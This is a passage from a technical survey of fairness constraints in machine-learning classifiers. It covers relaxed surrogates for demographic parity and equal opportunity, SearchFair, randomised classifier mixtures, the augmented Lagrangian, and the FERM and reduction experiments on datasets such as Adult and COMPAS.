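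Lohaus and colleagues object that the bound comes too late to be useful. The extra term is not convex in the weights, so Donini and colleagues do not limit it during training and only check it afterwards. By then one can compute the true gap directly by counting approvals. A guarantee in advance would need a class of models in which the extra term is small for every member, and Lohaus and colleagues doubt that such a class exists. Linear classifiers do not qualify, because scaling all the weights and the intercept towards zero leaves the decisions unchanged but moves each m towards the group's average sign. For the lender's true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.75, the average signs are 0.6 and 0.5, and the extra term approaches 0.55.

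### Shifting the decision boundary

The linear constraint ignores the intercept. Write the score as f(x) = g(x) + t, where t is the intercept. Then

relaxed gap: mean of (g + t) in a − mean of (g + t) in b = mean of g in a − mean of g in b

true gap: share of a with g > −t − share of b with g > −t

The intercept cancels from the first line but not from the second. Lohaus and colleagues give a single proof of this for the constraints of Zafar and colleagues and of Donini and colleagues, because both are weighted sums of scores whose weights add up to zero.

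Suppose each group has four creditworthy applicants. Before adding the intercept, the scores are −3, 1, 1 and 1 in group a and −1, −1, −1 and 3 in group b. Both means are zero, so the classifier satisfies FERM's constraint exactly, whatever the intercept:

| Intercept | Approved in a | Approved in b | True gap (a − b) | Relaxed gap | Extra term in Proposition 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
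| −2 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | −0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | −0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Moving the boundary changes both the size of the true gap and which group benefits. If each group has 100 people, group a could have 99 scores of 1 and one of −99, and group b the same scores with opposite signs. The true gap is then 0.98, but the relaxed gap is zero.

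Lohaus and colleagues mapped every possible straight boundary for 600 artificial points with two features. The true gap varied with both slope and intercept, but the relaxed gap varied only with slope, so training picks the intercept only to lower the loss. A lender can at least try several intercepts after training and count the approvals at each, because changing the intercept can't break the linear constraint.

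### Why flexible models escape the constraint

Lohaus and colleagues then tested the linear constraint on 1,000 training points from Adult. Their classifier, much like a kernel SVM, used a Gaussian (RBF) kernel to score each person by weighted similarity to a set of training points. They varied the fairness tolerance and the regularisation strength (the penalty on large weights) and measured demographic parity on test data.

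When regularisation was weak, allowing a complex model, the fairness tolerance had no effect on the gap in positive rates. Tightening the tolerance reduced the gap only when regularisation was strong. The classifier's fairness therefore depended on regularisation, which is meant to control overfitting.

Their explanation is that a flexible model can close the gap in means by changing the scores of a few selected people, which need not increase the hinge loss. Suppose group b has 100 members and its mean score is 0.5 below group a's. Raising one creditworthy member's score from 1 to 51 closes the gap completely. That person's hinge loss stays at zero, and no decision changes. Only the penalty on large weights discourages such changes, so the constraint has little effect when that penalty is weak.

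A linear classifier is much less able to meet the relaxed constraint while remaining unfair, because changing a weight changes the score of everyone who has the feature. The linear constraint is therefore more useful for linear models. On Adult and the Dutch census, Lohaus and colleagues found reasonable gaps with a linear kernel and much larger ones with the Gaussian kernel.

CelebA was an exception. The task was to predict whether a celebrity was smiling from 38 yes-or-no descriptions of each photograph, with groups defined by sex. For the linear model, the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues cut the relaxed gap from 0.51 to 0.02, but the true gap in positive rates fell only from 0.25 to 0.21.

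Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, offer a reason why linear models can also meet a relaxed constraint and still be unfair. In the logistic regressions they trained, 7.6% of test cases on Adult, 5.1% on COMPAS and 0.8% on a bank marketing dataset were unusually far from the decision boundary, and nearly all of these were positive predictions. A few very confident positive predictions can therefore strongly influence a group's mean score, although each counts only once in the group's rate of positive predictions.

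Regularisation also affects how to interpret FERM's results. Donini and colleagues kept every regularisation strength that gave at least 90% of the best accuracy, then chose the one with the lowest DEO. Lohaus and colleagues argue that this makes it unclear whether the constraint or the selection produced the fairness. On Adult, a linear SVM selected in the same way had a DEO of 0.09 without the constraint and 0.01 with it, so selection alone does not explain the low DEO there. Selection may still have helped the constraint work, since it can favour the simpler models on which the constraint has an effect.

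### Relaxations that respond to the intercept

The convex-concave constraint of Zafar and colleagues replaces f(x) with min(0, f(x)), so a high score cannot offset a low one. Lohaus and colleagues found that, on their artificial data, the constraint followed the true gap more closely than the linear version did, but was still far from that gap for classifiers that did not treat everyone alike.

The relaxation fails in the example with eight applicants. At an intercept of 0, the average of min(0, f(x)) is −0.75 in both groups, so the relaxed gap is zero although the true gap is 0.50. At an intercept of −2, the average is −2 in group a and −2.25 in group b, so group a appears to be ahead, but the only approved applicant is in group b.

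Yongkai Wu, Lu Zhang and Xintao Wu proposed a different relaxation in 2019. They enclose the true gap between a convex upper bound and a concave lower bound, and limit both. With the hinge, the upper bound is the relaxed gap that Cotter and colleagues use:

mean of max{0, 1 + f(x)} in a + mean of max{0, 1 − f(x)} in b − 1

The problem stays convex, and Wu and colleagues derived limits on the two bounds that would keep the true gap within a chosen range. Lohaus and colleagues showed that often no classifier can satisfy both limits. On their artificial data, none could when the permitted gap was 1.13 or less in each direction. A gap between two rates can never exceed 1, so every symmetric guarantee that a classifier could meet ruled nothing out. If the permitted gap was zero in one direction, it had to exceed 1.95 in the other. This happens because the hinge versions of the two one-sided gaps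 always add up to at least 2, which also made the guarantee of Cotter and colleagues empty.

### SearchFair

The method that Lohaus and colleagues propose, SearchFair, uses a relaxation only to steer the classifier and judges fairness by counting decisions. It minimises

average loss + λ·R(f) + β·(squared size of the weights)

where R is a convex approximation of the signed gap. R has no absolute value around it, so a large enough λ can push the classifier past equality until it favours the other group. If the ordinary classifier favours group a, R can be the hinge upper bound above, and if it favours group b, the same bound with the groups exchanged. The bound is now a penalty instead of a constraint, so it cannot leave the problem without a solution.

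The search has four steps:

1. Train with λ = 0 and with λ = 1, and check that the true gaps have opposite signs.
2. Train with λ halfway between the two values and count the decisions to get the true gap.
3. Keep the half of the interval in which the gap changes sign, and repeat. Lohaus and colleagues used ten repetitions, which narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its length.
4. Return whichever of the two remaining classifiers has the smaller gap.

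The search works because the true gap is a continuous function of λ, so if it is positive at one λ and negative at another, it must be zero somewhere in between. Lohaus and colleagues prove continuity under fairly mild conditions. The objective must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The squared penalty on the weights ensures this. A small change in λ then changes the best classifier and each person's score only slightly, so only people very close to the boundary can get a different decision. The theorem also assumes that a negligible share of the population lies exactly on the boundary. Few decisions therefore change, so the gap also changes only slightly.

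The theorem concerns the whole population. In a sample, group b's approval rate moves in steps (of 1/300 for the lender), so the search may skip past a gap of zero, and the measured gap still differs from the true one because of sampling error. Lohaus and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 Adult points and found a fair region at every regularisation strength, including the weak ones where the linear constraint had no effect. On CelebA, the linear SearchFair model had a true gap of 0.02 but a relaxed gap of 0.42, so a tight linear constraint would have excluded this nearly fair classifier.

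Continuity does not guarantee accuracy. The error on CelebA rose from 16% to 19%, but on Adult SearchFair reached demographic parity only by giving nearly everyone the same prediction.

Song and colleagues have since supplied part of the missing theory, for objectives that also add a signed fairness term to the loss. They ask when minimising the relaxed objective gives the same decisions as minimising the true error and the true fairness term with the same λ. The answer depends on the slopes of the two losses at a score of zero and on how they combine, so a fairness loss may suit only some accuracy losses. They derive guarantees for versions of the logistic, hinge and exponential losses. But their theory assumes the classifier can be any function of the features, so it does not cover a linear SVM or a linear logistic regression.

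### Tighter surrogates

Another repair is to replace the score with something closer to a yes-or-no decision. Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, use

tanh(c·max{0, f(x)})

which is 0 for every rejected applicant and rises towards 1 for approved ones. With their choice of c = 3, it is 0.29 at a score of 0.1, 0.91 at 0.5 and 0.995 at 1. For the eight applicants at an intercept of 0, it gives a relaxed gap of 0.496, almost exactly the true 0.50.

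They prove that the function converges to the yes-or-no decision as c grows, but the proof does not bound the error at c = 3. A larger c approximates the decision better but makes the gradient less useful. The gradient is also exactly zero for everyone the classifier rejects, so the fairness term cannot directly raise a rejected applicant's score.

Padh and colleagues trained a small neural network, at each step choosing a direction that lowers both the ordinary loss and the relaxed gap. They compared its demographic parity with SearchFair's, using the figures from Lohaus and colleagues:

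| Dataset | SearchFair: gap | SearchFair: error | Tanh surrogate: gap | Tanh surrogate: error | Constant classifier: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.00 | 24% | 0.09 | 18% | 24% |
| COMPAS | 0.03 | 45% | 0.04 | 32% | 46% |
| Dutch census | 0.02 | 23% | 0.08 | 19% | 48% |
| CelebA | 0.01 | 17% | 0.06 | 16% | 48% |

SearchFair was fairer on all four datasets, but on Adult and COMPAS it was barely more accurate than a classifier that gives everybody the same answer. The tanh surrogate left larger gaps but kept most of the accuracy. Because one method used a neural network and the other did not, the table cannot show how much of the difference comes from the surrogate.

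Yao and colleagues compared surrogates for linear classifiers on Adult, COMPAS and the bank data. Their own surrogate multiplies the score by an adjustable factor and then applies a sigmoid. It gave smaller gaps than unbounded surrogates such as the linear and hinge, with similar accuracy and less variation between runs. They used the surrogate as a penalty, so the user still had to find the weight that produced an acceptable gap.

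### Smooth non-convex constraints

*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) imposes a hard constraint on such a surrogate. It uses both the sigmoid and a "smoothed step", a ramp from 0 to 1 with rounded corners. It trains the classifier by sequential quadratic programming, which finds each step by minimising a quadratic approximation of the loss subject to linear approximations of the constraints.

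Suppose the surrogate φ is within γ of 0 or 1 for every person in the training data. If the relaxed gap is at most ε, the true gap is at most ε + 2γ. The paper states this bound as ε + γ because its proof omits a factor of two. For example, if φ is 0.9 for everyone in group a and 0.1 for everyone in group b, then γ is 0.1 and the relaxed gap is 0.8, but the true gap is 1, which exceeds the 0.9 allowed by the paper's bound. The linear surrogate has no such bound because its values are unlimited.

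One can make γ small by multiplying the score by a large constant before applying φ. An ordinary sigmoid is within 0.01 of 0 or 1 only for scores at least 4.6 from the boundary. With a factor of 50, the score only needs to be about 0.09 from the boundary.

The experiments imposed a minimum ratio between the groups' positive rates, as in the 80% rule. Without scaling, the sigmoid fell well short of the requested ratio, while the smoothed step came close. With a scaling factor of 50, both surrogates matched the ratio almost exactly on training data, and the paper reports similar results for test data, both with and without scaling.

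Only one of the two experiments used a linear model, a logistic regression on records of American law students. At a required ratio of 0.8, its accuracy was 90.1%. Predicting the positive outcome for everyone would satisfy any ratio and be right 89.1% of the time, so we can learn little from this dataset about how much the constraint reduces accuracy. On Adult, a neural network reached 81.4% at the same ratio, compared with 75.6% for predicting a low income for everyone. This is stronger evidence, and it suggests that SearchFair's near-constant classifier on Adult was not the only option, although the models and features differed. Each training run on Adult took over six hours on a laptop with the smoothed step and two and a half hours with the covariance constraint. On the law data, both took about 11 minutes.

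### Shrinking the scores

A classifier can meet the constraint without becoming fairer even when the surrogate is tighter. Shrinking all the weights and the intercept by the same factor changes no decision, but it moves every score towards zero. Any continuous φ then approaches φ(0) for everyone, so the relaxed gap approaches zero. A linear classifier can therefore satisfy the constraint at any positive tolerance, however unfair its decisions are. This applies to the sigmoid, the smoothed step and the tanh function as much as to the linear surrogate.

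The training loss prevents the model from exploiting the loophole by shrinking its scores, because scores near zero give a log loss of about 0.69 per person, no better than a coin toss. With a factor of 50, the scores would have to shrink 50 times further, which would lose nearly everything the model could gain by predicting well. This helps to explain why scaling worked so well in the 2025 experiments. It also means a user has to check γ, or count the decisions, before relying on the result.

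Shrinking the scores can also satisfy a constraint that uses a convex substitute. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* replaces the clipped score in its ratio constraint with log₄(1 + exp(f(x))), which is 0.5 at a score of zero. When all scores are close to zero, the left-hand side of the constraint is about (r + 1)/2, where r is the required ratio. This is below the limit of 1 whenever r is below 1.

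SearchFair avoids the loophole because, like the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues, it chooses λ by checking the fairness of the classifier's actual decisions. For a linear SVM, or a logistic regression with a squared penalty on the weights, the search takes about a dozen convex training runs. For these models it is the most direct answer to the critique, if the lender also compares the result with a constant classifier. The smooth constraints let the user request a specific gap or ratio and can keep more accuracy, but training is no longer guaranteed to find a global optimum.

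## How each approach trades accuracy for fairness

A lender that tightens a fairness constraint usually has to accept more errors. The best available compromises form the Pareto frontier, the set of classifiers for which neither error nor unfairness can be reduced without increasing the other. Both approaches let the user pick a compromise by setting a tolerance ε, but the tolerances are in different units.

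### The tolerance and its price

In constrained ERM, ε limits a gap in average scores, so its useful range runs from zero to the gap of the classifier trained without the constraint, computed as |w·u|. A larger ε has no effect. When Hu and Chen trained SVMs on Adult with the covariance constraint, the constraint stopped having any effect at a tolerance of about 0.175. This upper end depends on the data and on the penalty on large weights.

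Donini and colleagues trained a kernel SVM on Drug, a dataset of 1,885 people, to predict who had ever used heroin. They tried ε = 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and as ε rose, the error fell and the DEO grew. This is the intended behaviour, but Lohaus and colleagues found that ε can have no effect when regularisation is weak.

In the reduction, ε is a permitted deviation in rates, and each constraint can have its own. A lender could allow 0.05 for true positive rates and 0.02 for false positive rates. The difference this makes is visible in an experiment by Cotter and colleagues, who trained linear models on Adult with their two-player method. They required the true positive rates of women, men, Black people and white people each to be at least 95% of the overall rate. On the test data, the two groups that fell short without constraints had these rates, as a percentage of the overall one:

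| Training | Women | Black people | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 89.5% | 81.6% | 14.2% |
| Relaxed rates for both players | 114% | 126% | 16.3% |
| Relaxed rates for the classifier player, true rates for the multipliers | 94.1% | 94.9% | 14.4% |

Training with relaxed rates throughout far exceeded the requirement and lost accuracy as a result. When the multipliers depended on the true rates, training achieved almost exactly the 95% requested.

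The multipliers also show how much the error would rise under a tighter limit. In the earlier example with two classifiers, the multiplier was 0.094, so tightening the limit by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.00094, or about one more mistake per 1,000 applicants. On the training data, the frontier of randomised classifiers is convex, so each further tightening of the same size raises the error by at least as much as the one before. Multiplying the current multiplier by the change in the limit therefore gives the least error that tightening could add and the most that loosening could remove.

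A fair SVM has a multiplier of this kind too, which Hu and Chen call the shadow price of fairness. They find the same asymmetry: tightening the constraint is sure to raise the training objective a lot when the multiplier is large, and loosening it lowers the objective only a little when the multiplier is small. But the multiplier is measured in units of the training objective (hinge loss plus the penalty on large weights) per unit of covariance. A lender can't convert it into mistakes per percentage point of approval rate without retraining the classifier and counting its mistakes.

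### Choosing a point on the frontier

Donini and colleagues mostly left ε at zero and tuned other settings. They tried 30 regularisation strengths and, for the Gaussian kernel, paired each with four kernel widths, for 120 combinations. They scored each candidate by ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the training data serves once as a test set for a model trained on the rest. They then applied the 90% rule mentioned earlier, choosing the setting with the lowest DEO among those close to the best accuracy.

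If the best accuracy is 0.80, the shortlist includes every setting with an accuracy of at least 0.72. The rule then selects a setting with an accuracy of 0.73 and a DEO of 0.04 over one with 0.79 and 0.05, because it gives no weight to differences in accuracy within the shortlist.

The 90% rule is risky when one label is much more common than the other. On Adult, an ordinary linear SVM had an accuracy of 0.78, so the cut-off is about 0.70. Predicting a low income for everybody has an accuracy of about 0.76, so it would make the shortlist with a DEO of zero. The lowest of 120 measured DEOs is also probably low partly by luck, so the selected model should be tested on fresh data, as Donini and colleagues did.

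Agarwal and colleagues ran the exponentiated-gradient algorithm at tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1 and got one randomised classifier for each. On the training data, these classifiers closely followed the frontier. A lender can also mix two of them to reach any point on the convex envelope of the results, which Agarwal and colleagues plotted. Each tolerance needs a complete run, so ten tolerances at 50 training rounds per run would take 500 rounds.

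A fair SVM can be computed for every tolerance ε without training at each one. An SVM solution assigns each training example a dual variable, which determines how strongly that example influences the weights. Hu and Chen showed that these variables change linearly with ε between breakpoints. Their algorithm starts at ε = 0, calculates the next breakpoint, moves to it and updates the slopes. The slopes determine the solution between breakpoints, so the user gets the whole range of classifiers.

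### Why mixing classifiers helps

Suppose the lender has two classifiers, C and D, and measures the gap as group a's approval rate minus group b's. C has an error of 0.15 and a gap of +0.18. D has an error of 0.16 and a gap of −0.06. Neither treats the groups equally, but the lender can use C for one applicant in four, chosen at random, and D for the others:

error = 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.1575

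gap = 0.25 × 0.18 − 0.75 × 0.06 = 0

A single classifier with no gap would need an error below 0.1575 to be a better choice, and the model class may not contain such a classifier.

Mixing classifiers can reduce error even if one classifier already meets the limit. With a tolerance of 0.06, the lender could use D alone, with an error of 0.16. Using C and D equally often also meets the limit, with a gap of 0.06 in the other direction, and reduces the error to 0.155.

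The lender has to draw a classifier separately for each applicant. If it drew one each morning and used it all day, the gap would be 0.18 on some days and −0.06 on others, and only the long-run average would be zero.

Some methods other than minimax also randomise. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, adjust a trained classifier by mixing thresholds within each group, and choose the mixture expected to change the fewest decisions.

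### The cost of random decisions

Two applicants with identical features can now get different decisions. This affects only applicants on whom C and D disagree. Switching from C to D changes the gap by 0.24, so the share of group a on which they disagree and the corresponding share of group b must add up to at least 0.24. If the groups are the same size, at least 12% of applicants get a random decision. For two such applicants with identical features, the probability that the lender approves one and rejects the other is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%. Someone rejected at random also has a reason to apply again.

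The lender must also keep and run every model in the mixture. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, consider randomisation impractical for this reason. The objection is strong for large neural networks but weak for linear models, because each additional linear classifier adds only a short list of weights.

On the other hand, *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) argues that randomised classifiers can help with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. An ordinary threshold approves one applicant and rejects another whose score is barely lower, whereas a randomised rule can give them nearly the same chance of approval. The mixture of C and D only partly achieves this, because the chance of approval still jumps by 0.25 at C's boundary and by 0.75 at D's, instead of by 1 as it would under an ordinary threshold.

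### Smaller mixtures

The linear programme that Cotter and colleagues use to shrink a mixture leaves at most m + 1 models for m fairness constraints, because it always has an optimal solution at a corner of the permitted region. With T models to choose from, at least T conditions hold with equality at a corner. One of these is that the probabilities sum to 1, and at most m are fairness constraints. Each of the remaining conditions, of which there are at least T − m − 1, sets one model's probability to zero, so at most m + 1 models are left.

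The four constraints on Adult therefore allowed a mixture of up to five models. The linear programme reduced 100 snapshots of the linear model to three. Test error fell from 14.4% to 14.2%, because the best mixture is at least as good on the training data as one that includes every snapshot. Women's true positive rate on the test data was 94.4% of the overall rate, slightly under the limit the mixture had met in training. If no mixture of the available models meets the limits exactly, Cotter and colleagues suggest searching for the smallest tolerance that some mixture can meet.

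### Removing the randomness

A mixture of two models still requires a random draw between them. Cotter and colleagues mention weighted voting and weighted averaging as ways to get a single classifier, but neither has a guarantee. In a weighted vote between C and D, D has three times the weight of C, so it decides every disagreement and the gap returns to −0.06. Averaging the weights of two linear models gives a third linear model, which may have a larger gap than either of them. The lender can also use a grid search or the final training run of Zhang and colleagues, with the drawbacks already described.

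Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, proved upper and lower bounds on how closely a deterministic classifier can approximate a randomised one. One of their methods uses hashing, in which a fixed formula turns a person's features into a random-looking number between 0 and 1. The lender could use C when this number is below 0.25 and D otherwise. Applicants with the same features then always get the same decision, even if they reapply. If applicants' features are varied enough, about a quarter of each group still gets C's decision, so the error and the gap stay close to those of the mixture. According to a referee's report published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, the deterministic classifiers performed close to the randomised one and better than a simple threshold.

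Hashing can give different decisions to people who are similar but not identical, since even a tiny difference in features produces an unrelated number. An applicant could report an income one dollar higher to get a new decision. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) studies deterministic classifiers that preserve the overall rates while still treating similar people alike, partly to protect against such manipulation.

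### The augmented Lagrangian

Boero and colleagues avoid the mixture by changing the penalty used in training. The ordinary Lagrangian charges λ·v for a violation v, and the augmented Lagrangian charges

λ·v + α·v²

where α is a positive number that the algorithm raises from time to time. To see the effect, suppose the lender also has a classifier E with no gap and an error of 0.17. Let v be the signed gap, and take λ = 0.0417, the multiplier at which C and D have the same penalised error:

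| | Error | Gap | Penalised error, α = 0 | Penalised error, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.15 | +0.18 | 0.1575 | 0.3195 |
| D | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.1575 | 0.1755 |
| E | 0.17 | 0 | 0.1700 | 0.1700 |

The ordinary method does not choose E at any value of the multiplier λ. The mixture of C and D has a penalised error of 0.1575 at every λ, so either C or D always has a penalised error at least that low. The squared term is zero for E and much larger for C than for D, so training with α = 5 chooses E.

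However, E has a higher error rate than the mixture, 17% compared with 15.75%. Boero and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best single model that meets the constraints, which can be less accurate than the best mixture. Their proofs also assume that each round of training gets close to a global optimum and that the losses change continuously with the weights, so they could cover a relaxed gap but not a gap in counted decisions.

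Boero and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS. Their constraints limited how much altering a protected attribute, such as gender, in a person's record could change that person's predicted probabilities. The ordinary method's multipliers oscillated, and switching the recorded gender changed 7.6% of its last model's predictions, compared with 1.5% for the augmented method's last model. The augmented method's last model alone was about as accurate and fair as drawing at random from the ordinary method's successive models. This is weak evidence about gaps in group rates, because the test used a single dataset and constrained individual predictions.

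### When a tighter limit makes both groups worse off

A lender can close a gap between two groups by approving more people in one or fewer in the other. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls the second way "levelling down" and notes that it does not directly benefit the group that was behind. The most accurate way to equalise true positive rates generally raises the lower rate and reduces the higher one.

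Hu and Chen found that tightening the fairness constraint on an SVM may help neither group or even harm both. A small enough tightening helps nobody because it doesn't move the decision boundary past anyone, so no decision changes. In their proof of harm, decisions change one person at a time. At some tolerances, tightening turns an approval into a rejection in one group and changes nothing in the other, so both groups can lose only over a wider tightening that includes several such changes.

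The results hold under three conditions. The constraint must affect the solution, which on the Adult dataset meant a tolerance ε below about 0.175. A positive prediction must be good for the person who gets it, which is doubtful for a loan that the borrower can't repay. And as ε falls, the training examples must reach particular kinds of breakpoints, where Hu and Chen assume that someone loses a positive prediction.

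The argument about breakpoints is flawed because Hu and Chen count an example as misclassified whenever its dual variable is at its maximum. In an SVM, that group also includes people on the correct side of the boundary but close to it, such as a creditworthy applicant with a score of 0.5. Examples enter or leave the group at a score of exactly 1 or −1, where no decision changes. The pseudocode for their welfare curves follows the same rule, so it counts some approved people as rejected and some rejected people as approved. The curves for the Adult dataset, which show worse outcomes at some stricter tolerances, are therefore less reliable than they appear.

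The lender's data can show that the conclusion is still correct. If the classifier uses only a credit score, a covariance limit of zero can remove that score, as in the earlier example, leaving only the SVM's intercept to fit. Of the 1,000 past applicants, 530 would default and 470 would repay, so the hinge loss is lowest at an intercept of −1, and the SVM rejects everybody. The two groups' approval rates fall from 50% and 36% to zero, which satisfies demographic parity perfectly but leaves both groups and the lender worse off.

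A fairness penalty can also make a classifier inefficient, meaning that another classifier could reduce one group's loss without raising the other's. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) trained classifiers on three tasks with a penalty for individual unfairness, compared the losses of groups such as men and women, and found that increasing the penalty led to this inefficiency.

By contrast, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) proves that, in its model, changing the weight on fairness can never raise both groups' losses or lower both. The proof assumes that costs are strictly convex and that each group's loss can change independently of the other's. The second assumption fails for a linear classifier with shared weights, as the example with a single credit score shows. The harm to both groups may therefore come more from the restricted choice of classifiers than from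 the goal of equal rates. A lender can check for this harm by recording each group's approval rate, as well as the gap between the rates, at every tolerance it tries.

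## Experiments by the authors of each method

Donini et al. and Agarwal et al. both published tests of their methods in 2018. Each group reported that its method did at least as well as most of the methods they compared it with, but neither group tested the other's method.

### The datasets

The two papers used seven public datasets between them:

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | FERM tests: people, groups | Reduction tests: people, groups |
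|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 45,222; men and women | 48,842; men and women, or four groups by gender and race |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 6,172; white and all others | 7,918; white and Black |
| Arrhythmia | Normal or irregular heartbeat | 452; men and women | – |
| German | Good or bad credit risk | 1,000; foreign or not | – |
| Drug | Ever having used heroin | 1,885; white and all others | – |
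| Law School | Passing the bar exam | – | 20,649; white and Black |
| Dutch census | Having a prestigious occupation | – | 60,420; men and women |

Adult comes from the 1994 US census and is the most used dataset in research on fair classification. Barry Becker and Ron Kohavi, who prepared it, recorded each person's income only as above or below $50,000. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), some results on Adult may be an artefact of that threshold, and this dataset alone does not justify broad conclusions.

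The news organisation ProPublica assembled the COMPAS data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, to investigate a risk score used in American courts. Donini and colleagues merged everyone who was not white into one group, while Agarwal and colleagues dropped everyone who was neither white nor Black. Both practices are common. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) could reconstruct how 59 publications had handled race in COMPAS: 38 had discarded some groups, 20 had merged some, and only one had used the data unchanged.

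Some details of the FERM datasets are uncertain. The paper's table lists 1,700 people for German, but *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (2021) gives the usual figure of 1,000. Donini and colleagues also write that they used the COMPAS file on violent reoffending, but their 6,172 records are very close to the 6,167 that *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* lists for rearrest within two years, so they may have used the general file instead. Their choice of groups for German is sound, whereas Simson and colleagues found that 10 of 22 publications using German had extracted each person's sex from it, although the dataset doesn't contain that information.

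### The tests of FERM

Donini and colleagues began with two-dimensional artificial data, with 200 positive training examples in group b and 1,000 examples in every other combination of group and label. Group a's positive examples are centred on (−1, −1) and its negative examples on (1, 1), while group b's are centred on (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) respectively. Weights of (−1, −1) suit group a, but they give positive examples an average score of 2 in group a and 0 in group b, so an ordinary SVM tends to reject the positive examples in group b. At ε = 0, FERM's weights must be roughly proportional to (1, −3), which give the positive examples in both groups an average score of 2.

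FERM produced similar true positive rates on these data, and Donini and colleagues considered its accuracy good. But it must have had some downside for group a, because the distance between that group's two class averages, relative to the length of the weight vector, falls from 2.8 to 1.3.

For the real data they kept ε at zero, tuned the other settings by cross-validation, and repeated the procedure ten times. On Adult they used the standard test set once, so those figures have no measure of spread. They used only datasets on which an SVM had a DEO above 0.1 even after tuning by the 90% rule, and discarded several common ones, such as Diabetes and Heart. This filter makes sense for testing whether a method can close a gap, but we learn little about how much the constraint reduces accuracy when the gap is already small. A dataset as small as Arrhythmia may also have passed the filter partly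 by chance.

The competitors were an SVM tuned only for accuracy, an SVM tuned by the 90% rule, the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, and the constraint of Zafar and colleagues on misclassified cases. With linear models that had the group as a feature, the results on test data were as follows, with accuracy first and DEO second:

| Dataset | SVM tuned for accuracy | SVM tuned by the 90% rule | Post-processing | Zafar and colleagues | FERM |
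|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 0.79 / 0.14 | 0.78 / 0.13 | 0.74 / 0.07 | 0.71 / 0.03 | 0.79 / 0.04 |
| COMPAS | 0.76 / 0.17 | 0.75 / 0.15 | 0.67 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.10 | 0.76 / 0.04 |
| Adult | 0.81 / 0.14 | 0.80 / 0.13 | 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.78 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.01 |
| German | 0.71 / 0.17 | 0.69 / 0.11 | 0.61 / 0.15 | 0.62 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.05 |
| Drug | 0.81 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.41 | 0.77 / 0.22 | 0.69 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.05 |

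FERM's most impressive result was on Drug, where it cut the DEO from 0.44 to 0.05 and lost only two points of accuracy. The method of Zafar and colleagues got the DEO slightly lower but lost 12 points. On COMPAS and German, FERM was both fairer and more accurate than the two rival fairness methods. On Adult, it was the fairest method but the least accurate.

The Adult result looks weaker when compared with a constant classifier, which has a DEO of zero and, according to *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021), an accuracy of 75.4% on the test set. FERM's accuracy of 0.77 is barely better, so it lost most of the ordinary SVM's advantage over the constant classifier. When Donini and colleagues left gender out of the features, linear FERM scored 0.75, which is no better than the constant classifier. On German, a constant classifier would score about 0.70, because about 70% of the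 people in the dataset are good credit risks. Neither FERM at 0.69 nor the ordinary SVM at 0.71 did much better than that, so the small loss of accuracy on German is not evidence that a classifier can be made fair while staying accurate.

FERM did much better on Adult with a Gaussian kernel. Its accuracy was 0.81 and its DEO was 0.01, compared with 0.84 and 0.18 for the ordinary kernel SVM. This is the paper's best evidence that a classifier can nearly close the gap on Adult and still be useful, although Lohaus and colleagues later measured large gaps in positive rates on that dataset with the same kind of kernel and constraint.

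Results varied widely between repetitions on the smaller datasets. On German, the SVM tuned by the 90% rule had a DEO of 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and FERM had 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.03. FERM's advantage is much less certain there than on Drug, where the SVM had 0.41 ± 0.06 and FERM had 0.05 ± 0.03.

Using the group at decision time also lowered FERM's DEO. The linear version had a DEO of 0.05 on Drug and 0.04 on COMPAS with the group, compared with 0.10 and 0.07 without it. Ordinary SVMs became less fair with the group. On Drug, the DEO of the SVM tuned for accuracy rose from 0.25 to 0.44 when ethnicity was an input. For a lender that may not use the group in its decisions, the relevant results are those without it, where FERM's DEO on Drug was 0.10, compared with 0.25 for that SVM.

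Donini and colleagues also trained Lasso on Arrhythmia after applying their preprocessing step. This fair Lasso had a DEO of 0.03 and an accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.11 and 0.79 for an ordinary Lasso tuned for accuracy. With half the training data, the ordinary Lasso's DEO rose to 0.15, but the fair Lasso's stayed at 0.03. The fair models also used about 8 features instead of 23. This is probably due to the tuning rule, since an ordinary Lasso tuned by the same rule used only 5.

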